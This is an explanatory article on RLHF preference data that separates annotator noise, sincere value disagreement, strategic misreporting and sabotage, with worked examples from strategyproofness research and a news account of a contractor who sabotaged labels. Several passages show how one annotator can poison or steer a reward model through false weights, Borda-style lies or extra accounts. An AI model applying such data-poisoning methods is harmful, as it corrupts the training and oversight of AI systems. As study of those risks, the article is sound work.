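# Telling strategic misreporting apart from noise and genuine value disagreement in preference data

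## Why annotators disagree, and which disagreements count as errors

Preference data are people's judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. Companies that build chatbots pay annotators to make these judgments, and train their models towards the outputs the annotators favour. Annotators often disagree. One who departs from the rest may have clicked carelessly, may hold different values, or may be trying to steer the finished system. A developer who throws out careless and manipulative labels therefore risks throwing out sincere dissent too. Telling these causes apart is partly a statistical problem, but it also requires first deciding whose judgment the labels should express, since a label can only be wrong by some standard.

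### From comparisons to a trained model

Most human preference data is used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then show annotators a prompt with two answers, ask them to pick the better one, and use the picks to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Annotators never compare most of these new answers, but they influence the policy through the reward model, which extends their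 choices to prompts and answers they have not seen.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, so they depend just as much on what the comparisons mean. Developers also use comparisons that AI models produce. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown.

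The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the chance that an annotator chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% with no gap, 1/(1 + 0.37) or about 73% with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2.

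Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice changes the gap between the two answers' scores, and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice less likely. At a gap of 1, a vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. These effects cancel when 73 in every 100 annotators choose A, so the gap settles at 1. The other 27 annotators keep the gap from growing further, but the formula assumes that each answer has one true score for everybody, which makes their votes chance variation around a shared opinion. Dissent can also disappear before the model is fitted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard practice to take a majority vote among the annotators and fit the reward model to the result.

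### Six routes to the same label

Zhang and colleagues reproduce a comparison from MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of answers. The user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word reply that the choice depends on personal preference. Suppose that three annotators choose the long answer and the fourth chooses the short one. The dataset entry is the same in all of the following cases.

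| Source of the label | What the fourth annotator believes | How the label relates to that belief | Why they chose the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or inattention | The long answer is better, or would seem so on a proper reading | Differs by accident | Haste, fatigue, a wrong click |
| No settled view | Neither answer is better | There is no belief for it to match | The task demanded a choice |
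| Different reading of the instructions | The short answer better fits "helpful" as they understand the word | Matches, but answers a different question | The instructions left the criterion open |
| Sincere value disagreement | The short answer is better by the criterion everyone is using | Matches | They care more about brevity than coverage |
| Strategic misreporting to promote one's own values | The long answer is better here, but the system should be briefer in general | Differs on purpose | To pull the trained system towards brevity |
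| Sabotage | The long answer is better | Differs on purpose | To make the trained system worse |

Noise consists of slips, inattention and the lack of a settled view. Researchers have long listed carelessness separately from malice. For example, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, lists mistakes due to limited time, attention or care separately from data poisoning by individual evaluators. It recommends quality checks and better selection of evaluators to counter poisoning, but concedes that simple mistakes will never go away entirely.

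Annotators may also lack a settled view, a less obvious problem that behavioural scientists have studied for sixty years. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that research to preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They start from a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude and hold that it carries no information about values. The form of a task can encourage non-attitudes. Lambert describes some early RLHF work that used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference still had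 to favour one answer.

People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate, although the information is identical. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on some constructed preferences can be defensible. An annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which is roughly what a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1 represents. But they object that the Bradley-Terry model also fits answers that reflect no preference, and answers that depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

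Annotators who want the same things can still disagree because they read the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not expose the problem. When the instructions cause the disagreement, the developer should rewrite them, whereas a real difference in values might call for a system that adapts to its users. Lambert says it is still an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

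Annotators sincerely disagree about values when they understand the question the same way and still answer differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that annotators differ in how much they care about factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone, and treats the resulting variation as an expression of human values, not as annotation error. Such a judgment is a minority view when fewer than half of the annotators share it. However, this kind of disagreement is hard to distinguish from misread instructions. Someone who ranks brevity above coverage could describe this as a value or as their understanding of the word "helpful", and it is not clear that either description would be wrong.

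In strategic misreporting, an annotator gives labels that differ from their own view in order to change the trained system. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Each annotator has true weights on the features of an answer, which determine how much they value it. An honest annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores computed from the true weights. A strategic annotator's choices follow the same formula with false weights, picked so that the policy trained on everyone's data scores higher on the true ones. Suppose the fourth annotator likes brevity but usually finds that useful detail outweighs it. Expecting the others to reward length, this annotator might label as if only brevity mattered, and might get a system closer to the one they want than honest labels would have produced.

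The definition concerns the weights behind the choices, so the false labels still contain ordinary randomness. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided a definition based on flipping individual labels because it would confuse manipulation with innocently correcting one's own random errors. Under their definition, a strategist and a sincere dissenter may share the same values but judge the pair at hand differently: the dissenter thinks the short answer is better, while the strategist thinks the long one is better and reports the opposite.

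Sabotage is strategic misreporting meant to make the model worse. The saboteur picks bad answers and has no preferred system to promote. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research that assumes an adversary corrupts some fraction of the data and looks for training methods that still work. Unlike methods that try to give annotators an incentive to be honest, these methods don't need a theory of what the adversary wants.

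### A contractor who did both

The six categories classify labels, and one person can produce labels in several categories. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, an unnamed contractor who had worked on training models for various AI companies described two habits: choosing at random without paying attention to the answers, and deliberately choosing the worst answer to sabotage the training. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in International Business Times, quotes the contractor at greater length. The contractor doubted the effect, since hundreds of other people were also rating results, but felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse".

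The contractor's random choices are noise and the deliberate ones are sabotage, so calling the contractor simply unreliable or simply hostile would misdescribe half of the work. The two also affect a reward model differently. Suppose an honest annotator would choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time. Random clicking lowers that to 50%, which shrinks the estimated gap between the answers towards zero. Consistently reporting the opposite of one's judgment lowers it to 27%, which reverses the gap. Someone who splits their time equally between the two habits would choose A 38.5% of the time, but so might a sincere annotator with a mild preference for B, so labels alone can't always reveal an annotator's motives.

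This is one anonymous account, so it shows that the two behaviours can occur together but not how common either is. Most of Cox's article is about a different practice. Contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people, lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Such judgments fit the six categories poorly. They are not the annotator's own view, but the one dismissed contractor Cox quotes on the subject wanted only "a little boost" and was not trying to influence the model. Inattention is the closest category, although an AI model's choices are far from random.

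### What lies behind disagreement in real datasets

Zhang and colleagues have looked most directly at how these causes show up in ordinary preference data. Their study first circulated in October 2024 and describes chatbot answers from that period. It uses two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs and 189 annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five judgments per pair from a pool of roughly 1,000 people. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Annotators held strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

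To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset to check their agreement on the categories. It was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
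|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
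| Errors | Hallucinations and other flaws in the answers | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. The refusal categories depend heavily on what users asked. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection of potentially harmful requests, and disagreements over safety account for 16% in that dataset but don't appear in the HelpSteer2 column. The last row refers to mistakes by the AI, not the annotator. One annotator may miss a false statement that another catches, or both may see it and differ on how much it matters, so some of the disagreements in this row are probably due to annotator error.

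Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotator error. This goes somewhat further than their method allows, because they inferred the causes from the text of the pairs and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. When two answers differ greatly in length, a reader can see that a reasonable person might prefer either one, but not whether the annotator weighed them or clicked without looking. The gold and silver necklace is their example of a disagreement about verbosity, and each of the six explanations given for it above fits that classification. Their categories don't include inattention or deliberate misreporting, so the analysis could not have found either. It does make it hard to maintain that disagreement is mere noise, since so many of the disputed pairs differed in ways that people could reasonably disagree about.

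The study also tested whether standard reward models give disputed pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones, using the gaps to identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. On a scale where 0.5 equals guessing, Bradley-Terry models trained on the two datasets scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority votes or on every individual label. Models that the researchers trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average scored between 0.58 and 0.65. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a later paper that also treats disagreement as a possible sign of ambiguity or plural values, warns that even a method designed for diversity can end up selecting a single answer as its target.

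### Whose judgment a label should express

Knowing exactly what an annotator was thinking would not settle whether a label is an error, because that also depends on the annotator's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case. In the evidence model, they provide independent information about facts, such as whether a dose of medication is correct, or about a community's beliefs, such as whether it finds an expression offensive. In the authority model, they have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population, as a kind of "mini-legislature". For annotators to have that standing, Coyne requires that they be a random or representative selection of people, and probably also that the designers consent to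 be bound by their decisions.

A prompt in MultiPref asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline is never acceptable, and the other describes some methods. Suppose three annotators prefer the first answer, and the fourth sincerely prefers the second after careful thought.

Under extension, a label is correct if it matches what the designers would have said. If their policy is to discourage physical discipline, the fourth label is a mistake and they have no reason to keep it. This holds even if the annotator was sincere, because nobody asked for the annotator's own values. If their policy is to answer such questions, the other three labels are mistakes, even though they are the majority.

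When labels are treated as evidence, whether the fourth label is an error depends on what it is evidence of. If the question is whether the methods injure animals, and the four annotators are equally competent and judge independently, the agreement of the other three suggests that the fourth is wrong. If the fourth is a vet, however, that dissent might deserve more weight than the others' agreement. If the question is what the public finds acceptable, the fourth label is accurate evidence that some people accept the methods, and deleting it would distort the estimate.

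On the authority view, a label is a vote. It can be in the minority without being mistaken, and a developer who discards it before combining the labels denies the annotator a say. But Coyne requires the vote to reflect a reasonable view of the value in question, such as harmfulness.

Published projects differ along these lines. In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning their InstructGPT model to their own preferences, and they counted agreement with their judgments below 75% against a prospective annotator. Coyne classifies this as extension. In a 2022 project, Anthropic researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not select them by agreement, and banned only a small number for very poor work. Coyne classifies that as evidence. An attentive annotator with unusual values could have failed OpenAI's screening but stayed in Anthropic's pool.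 Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method that lets a developer specify which people or groups should determine a system's verdict, and in what proportions.

Some annotator roles contradict each other, since a company cannot claim that its annotators speak for the public while it removes those who disagree with the company. Agreement among annotators is a sensible measure of quality when there is one right answer. But when annotators represent a divided population, low agreement may accurately reflect its views, and a filter that rewards agreement can remove minority views as if they were mistakes. Vague instructions may also cause some of the disagreement, because they leave annotators to interpret their role differently. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they could not have known whether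 to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words.

What is wrong with a strategic label also depends on the annotators' role. If they are an extension of the designers, strategic labels and sincere dissent are both errors because neither expresses the designers' judgment, so a developer could correct both without telling them apart. If their labels are evidence, the distinction matters a great deal, because a strategic label is false testimony and a sincere one is not. The case is harder if annotators have the authority to decide. One could tolerate strategic labels, just as elections count tactical votes like any others, but an annotator who exaggerates may gain influence over those who report honestly, and the group's claim to decide rests largely on its members representing the public fairly.

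Coyne advises dividing annotation by subject instead of looking for a single answer. Designers would mostly settle questions of tone, annotators would supply evidence on factual accuracy, and a representative group would decide how the system handles political controversy. The same annotator could then be wrong about a dosage and out of line with company policy on tone, but on politics would only be outvoted, not mistaken.

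## What labels alone can and cannot reveal

People can gain by misreporting whenever a system responds to their reports. Suppose five annotators each state how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale where 0 is the present level, and the developer sets the chatbot to the mean of their reports. Their true positions are -1, 0, 0, 1 and 2. If everyone is honest, the mean is 0.4. If the last annotator reports 5 instead of 2, the mean rises to 1.0, which is closer to what they want. A report of 10 would bring it to exactly 2. The report of 5 leaves the other four annotators worse off as a group, because their combined distance from the chatbot's setting grows from 2.8 to 4.0.

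The other annotators could retaliate. If the one who wants -1 reports -5, the mean drops to 0.2, and the setting depends on who is willing to exaggerate as well as on what people want. The developer also can't tell from the labels alone that the annotator who reported 5 was exaggerating, because someone who really wanted 5 would have reported the same number.

In preference data, annotators choose between two answers without stating a position. Their choices are still used to estimate what they value, and they can distort that estimate through the answers they choose.

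### A model of strategic annotators

Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategic misreporting within a mathematical model. Each of $k$ annotators receives a fixed list of answer pairs and controls only the labels. An answer's value to an annotator is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness, using that annotator's own weights. Annotator $i$ labels by their true weights $\theta_i^*$ if honest, and by false weights $\tilde\theta_i$ if strategic. A training method then turns everyone's labels into a policy.

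The annotator's payoff, $J_i$, is the average worth of the policy's answers at the true weights. Annotators in this model therefore care about how the finished system behaves, whatever scores the reward model gives along the way. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can raise their expected payoff by using false weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

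$D_i^*$ stands for annotator $i$'s honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ for labels based on false weights, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's labels, and $\hat\pi$ for the resulting policy. The inequality must hold for every annotator, every choice of false weights and any labels the others might report, so under a strategyproof method an honest annotator never has to guess what the others will do.

Existing methods fail this test, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show with an example of two annotators and two answers. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 of each quality, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. With honest labels, A is worth 0.5 to both annotators, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so a method that maximises average welfare picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike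 warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported value to them falls to zero and its average falls to 0.25. B's average stays at 0.375, so the method picks B. The chosen answer's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for the first annotator and falls from 0.5 to zero for the second.

Protecting the worst-off annotator does not prevent a lie from changing which answer is chosen. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, chooses the policy under which the worst-off annotator does best. In a variant of the example, the second annotator cares equally about detail and warmth, and the first tells the same lie. The lie makes the first annotator appear worst off under answer A, so the method switches to B.

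### How much damage one annotator can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can eliminate almost all of the welfare that honest labels would have produced. Their worst-case example uses a feature that nobody cares about. A method that is open to manipulation could still produce a good policy most of the time.

In a version with ten annotators, nine care only about accuracy and the tenth cares only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and zero on everything else. Answer B scores zero on accuracy, 0.01 on humour and 0.99995 on emoji use, which no annotator values. With honest labels, the method picks A. But the tenth annotator labels as if only emoji mattered, with a weight of 9. The reported weights now give A a total of 8.9991 and B a total of 8.9996, so the method picks B. True total welfare falls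 from almost 9 to 0.01, and the tenth annotator gains only 0.01.

The lie works because the rule lets one person's reported weight equal the other nine people's weights combined. The lie would have failed if each weight were capped at 2. The proof also assumes unlimited labels. In real data, someone with a weight of 9 on emoji would choose the answer with one more unit of emoji 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a weight of 5. A few hundred labels could not reliably distinguish the two weights. The result therefore shows that standard methods guarantee no minimum level of welfare, but it is a poor estimate of the damage a typical manipulator would do.

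Making a method strategyproof also limits the welfare it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however many labels it receives.

The proof turns any election into a training problem with one prompt and one possible answer for each candidate. Each annotator values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a voting rule under which nobody gains by lying. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two candidates. With ten annotators, a method that always follows one of them may choose the answer the other nine consider worst, even if those nine agree on another that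 would have been worth nearly ten times as much in total. A method that can only choose between two answers may exclude a third that everyone prefers.

Choosing at random doesn't help. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer but share the same second choice. The shared second choice is worth nearly 10 in total, and each favourite only about 1. A method that follows a randomly picked annotator always selects someone's favourite. A method that chooses between two randomly picked answers will seldom include the shared second choice if there are many answers.

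Real disagreements may be milder than the worst case. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They estimated each participant's weights and simulated a strategyproof rule that follows randomly chosen participants. The rule's welfare loss is unbounded in theory, but on these four datasets it lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because the extreme patterns that cause the worst case did not occur. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians, which avoids the $1/k$ limit by assuming more about the available policies.

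### The useful lie depends on the aggregation rule

When a developer averages the labels, an annotator can pull the result toward their own preference by exaggerating. Other rules reward different kinds of misreporting, so a strategic annotator needs some idea of how the developer will combine the labels. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on learned voting rules, that contributors who understand the rule can influence the result through both their labels and their choice of which comparisons to provide.

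The usual practice is to pool all comparisons and fit one Bradley-Terry model, ignoring who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to another one. The Borda count is also a voting rule, and voting theorists have long known that it can reward lying.

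For example, suppose three annotators compare every pair of four answers. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each answer appears in nine comparisons. With honest labels, A wins eight and B wins seven, so A gets the highest score. If the third annotator labels as if A were the worst answer, A wins only six and B gets the highest score with seven. This requires two false labels, one comparing A with C and the other comparing A with D. The third annotator's label comparing A with B is still honest, so a developer who checked only the comparisons between the two leading answers would find no manipulation.

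Wojtowicz and colleagues studied misreporting of preference strength in a pooled model that chooses between answers with the probabilities it has learned, rather than being pushed towards its highest-scoring answer. Suppose two annotators with equal influence disagree about a pair. One favours A by a score gap of 1, and the other favours B by the same amount. If both label honestly, they choose A 73% and 27% of the time, so the model chooses A 50% of the time. If the first annotator exaggerates the gap to 3, they choose A 95% of the time, and the model's rate rises to 61%. Further exaggeration always raises the rate slightly, towards a limit of about 63%, so no level of exaggeration is optimal for the annotator.

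Annotators who always choose the answer they prefer cannot exaggerate their preference, because they already choose that answer every time. They can misreport only by picking the answer they like less, which makes the model give that answer more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this deterministic limit. They assume that values are weighted sums of features, as Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume, and that the system gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. When annotators are decisive but not perfectly consistent, the model comes close to the strategyproof rule.

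This result is compatible with the Borda example because the two cases differ in what happens after fitting. The annotators in the Borda example were also perfectly consistent, but lying still helped the liar because the developer uses only the highest-scoring answer. The system never gives C or D, so the false votes for them over A do the liar no harm. If the system instead chose between pairs with its learned probabilities, those votes would make it give C or D in place of A more often, which the liar would dislike. RLHF pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the deterministic result is most reassuring when that push is weak.

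An annotator who exaggerates every preference by the same factor, such as by tripling all their score gaps, picks the answer they truly prefer more often than they would by labeling honestly. If the randomness in their honest labels came from haste, exaggerating would produce the same labels as reading more carefully, and the developer would probably welcome either change. Exaggeration does more harm when the randomness reflects a weak preference, because the system then treats that preference as a strong one.

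Perfectly consistent choices also do not show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value each from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10 units each. Showing it then brings an average gain of 1.2. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, there would be an average loss of 0.4. In both cases, 80% of the labels go against the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average values from such data, however many labels there are. Labels that leave no room for exaggeration also prevent a minority from honestly reporting that it has more at stake.

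### Why a person's labels cannot expose the lie

Pooled labels can show that something unrecorded is affecting people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, then calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between the answers. For one type of model, the share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop revealed a conflict even though the model's training data did not record that there were two sets of instructions. It did not reveal the cause, because differences in values, random errors or deliberate misreporting could also have lowered the share.

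A developer who records which annotator made each label can go further and estimate every person's weights. But these are the weights the person labelled with. Suppose a strategic annotator labels $n$ pairs using false weights $\tilde\theta$. The probability of any particular set of labels $o_1, \dots, o_n$ is

$$\Pr(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid \text{true weights } \theta^*, \text{ reported weights } \tilde\theta) \;=\; \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_{\tilde\theta}(o_j)$$

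where $P_{\tilde\theta}(o_j)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of label $o_j$ at the false weights. The true weights do not appear on the right-hand side. For an honest annotator whose true weights happen to be $\tilde\theta$, the probability is exactly the same.

An annotator who favours A over B by a gap of 1 would honestly choose A 73% of the time. If they instead report a gap of 3, they choose A 95% of the time, as would an honest annotator whose true gap is 3. The same holds for all their other pairs and for any patterns across pairs, because both annotators draw their labels from the same distribution. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the gap of 3.

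No statistical test on these labels can separate a strategist who reports certain weights from an honest annotator who holds them. A test that flags 90% of such strategists will also flag 90% of such honest annotators, and making it stricter or more lenient changes both rates equally. This limit follows from the definition of a strategic annotator, so better statistics can't remove it.

Comparing the annotator with everyone else also shows how common their weights are. Suppose that among 1,000 annotators, five honestly hold an unusual set of weights and another five pretend to. The developer can identify this group of ten from the labels, and each member has a 50% chance of being a strategist. But the developer can't calculate that chance without knowing how many people lie, which the labels do not show. If only one person honestly held these weights and five still pretended to, the chance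 that a member is lying would rise to 83%. The honest annotator would look more suspicious only because fewer people share their view. A filter that treats unusual labels as evidence of manipulation will therefore penalize the smallest minorities most.

The argument also assumes that an honest person could hold any weights that a strategist might report. If a developer can rule some weights out, lies are easier to detect. In the example with the ten annotators, a developer who knew that nobody cares about emoji would spot the lie. But the developer has to learn about people's true values from something other than the suspect's labels, and may get them wrong. A developer who has never met anyone with a certain view may conclude too quickly that nobody holds it.

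Real manipulators might be easier to catch than those in the model, who imitate a person with other values perfectly across hundreds of pairs. Someone who sometimes forgets to lie, or forgets which values they are pretending to hold, could leave contradictions in their labels. However, honest people contradict themselves too, and a manipulator could use an AI model to keep their labels consistent.

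### Random flips leave a trace

Labels can reveal more about some kinds of noise. Suppose an annotator accidentally reverses 20% of their labels, whatever the pair. If the true score gap is $g$ and $\sigma(g)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the better answer, they choose it with probability

$$0.8\,\sigma(g) + 0.2\,(1-\sigma(g)) = 0.2 + 0.6\,\sigma(g)$$

With these errors, an annotator chooses the better answer 64% of the time when the gap is 1. An annotator who makes no such errors but has weaker preferences, with a gap of 0.57 where others have 1, would also choose it 64% of the time. The two can't be told apart by their labels on pairs of this difficulty.

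The two annotators differ on easier pairs. When the usual gap is 4, the annotator with weaker preferences has a gap of about 2.3 and chooses the better answer 91% of the time. The annotator who reverses labels chooses it only 79% of the time and can never exceed 80%, because they reverse even the most obvious choice one time in five.

| Annotator | Usual gap of 1 | Usual gap of 4 | Usual gap of 8 |
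|---|---|---|---|
| Typical preferences, no reversals | 73% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Typical preferences, 20% of labels reversed | 64% | 79% | 80% |
| Weaker preferences, no reversals | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| Gaps three times as large, sincerely held | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gaps three times as large, falsely reported | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The developer can tell the second and third rows apart by using graded items, which are pairs whose difficulty the developer already knows. But the last two rows are identical at every level of difficulty.

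Easy pairs are the most useful for telling reversals apart from weak preferences. With 100 labels at a gap of 1 and another 100 at a gap of 4, the two differ by only about one and a half standard errors, too little to rely on. Reaching three standard errors takes about 400 labels at each gap. If the easier pairs have a gap of 8, about 50 labels at each gap are enough.

This method needs several assumptions, the most important being that the annotator agrees with the grading. The developer has to know that the second set of pairs is four times as clear-cut for this annotator, not just for people in general. An honest annotator with different values might have gaps of 0.57 and 1.32 on the two sets, and would then choose the usual favourite 64% and 79% of the time, the same rates as someone who reverses a fifth of their labels. Graded items therefore work best when almost nobody could sincerely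 prefer the worse answer, for example because it is gibberish or ignores the question.

The Bradley-Terry formula also has to describe honest choices well, because the 91% comes from extending its curve from difficult pairs to easy ones. The reversals have to be equally likely on every pair, and real mistakes often aren't. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. An annotator who tends to choose the longer answer when tired would look like someone who values length.

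Even when all of these assumptions hold, the test can detect reversals but can't distinguish accidental ones from deliberate ones. A saboteur who reversed a random fifth of the labels would produce the same 64% and 79%.

### Information that can break the tie

A developer needs something that affects honest dissenters and strategists differently to tell them apart. More detailed feedback alone is not enough. An and Du cite a 2024 argument that choices between two answers can provide too little information to separate groups with different preferences, and that developers should collect richer judgments. Richer judgments may help map honest disagreement, but a strategist could rank three answers according to false weights as easily as two.

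Asking an annotator to judge the same pair again can show whether they have a settled view. Someone with a gap of 1 will give the same answer twice about 61% of the time, someone with a gap of 3 about 91% of the time, and someone who clicks at random 50% of the time. Repetition helps to identify noise, but it doesn't reveal strategic misreporting, because a strategist who always uses the same false weights is as consistent as an honest person who holds those weights.

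Pairs with an established right answer can expose carelessness and crude sabotage. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies this idea to ordinary chatbot users rather than paid professionals. Two models with a known difference in performance answer the same prompt, and the user's choice between them indicates how much weight that user's other labels deserve. Someone who misreports to achieve a specific goal can pass this check by answering honestly whenever the goal isn't involved, while a sincere user who prefers the weaker model's style may fail it.

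A developer who knows what an annotator stands to gain from the trained system can check whether the annotator's labels shift toward that gain where the stakes are high.

A strategist's best report depends on how much it counts and on what everyone else reports, but an honest report depends on neither. In the example with the five annotators, the last one has to report 10 to bring the mean to 2, because the other reports add up to zero. If the others added up to 8, an honest report of 2 would achieve the same result. If the annotator learns of such a change and moves from 10 to 2, a fixed sincere position cannot explain the move, though a change of mind or closer attention might. Even then, the developer needs both sets of labels and has to know how the conditions differed between them.

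**Links between accounts.** One person may control several accounts. If the last of the five annotators opens two more and honestly reports 2 from each, the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.86. Every report matches the person's true view, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag them, but the data overstates how many people hold that view. Similar labels across accounts could raise suspicion, but separate people who share a minority view would also label alike, so the developer needs other evidence, such as shared payment details or devices.

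## Collecting repeated and comparable judgments to separate noise from settled views

Many preference datasets record only a prompt, two answers and which answer won. They don't show whether the annotator would make the same choice a week later, or how other people judged the same pair. These two kinds of data test different explanations for an unusual label. A developer has to plan to collect them before annotation starts, because contractors who have moved on to other work will not come back to answer a question again.

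| What to collect | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent identifier for each annotator | Whether odd labels come from one person or many | Whether one person runs several accounts |
| Several annotators on each pair | Whether a label departs from other people's | Why it departs |
| Random assignment of pairs | Whether annotators differ or just saw different material | Why they differ |
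| Time spent on each pair | Haste and skipped texts | Whether a fast choice was careless or easy |
| The same pair again after a delay | Slips and the lack of a settled view | Whether a stable answer is sincere |
| The same pair with the answers swapped | A habit of choosing the left or first answer | Habits that follow the text, such as favouring length |
| The same request in different words | Dependence on wording | Whether the two versions really mean the same |
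| Pairs with a clear answer | Inattention and crude sabotage | Misreporting on selected topics |
| An "unsure" or "about the same" option | The lack of a settled view | Whether the annotator is undecided or saving effort |
| A short reason for the choice | Different readings of the instructions | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Comparisons between annotators are only fair if they judge similar material. If one annotator receives medical questions and another receives jokes, a high rate of disagreement could come from the person or from the batch. The cleanest solution is to have every annotator judge every item. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each judged all 400 pairs, with the two answers in random left-right order, which took 40,000 assignments. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a much smaller design. Six annotators each judged ten items of their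 own, balanced across types of prompt and model, plus two items that all six shared. They could call a tie and stated how confident they were. Two shared items might expose someone who misunderstood the task, but they are far too few to measure how one annotator's views differ from the others'.

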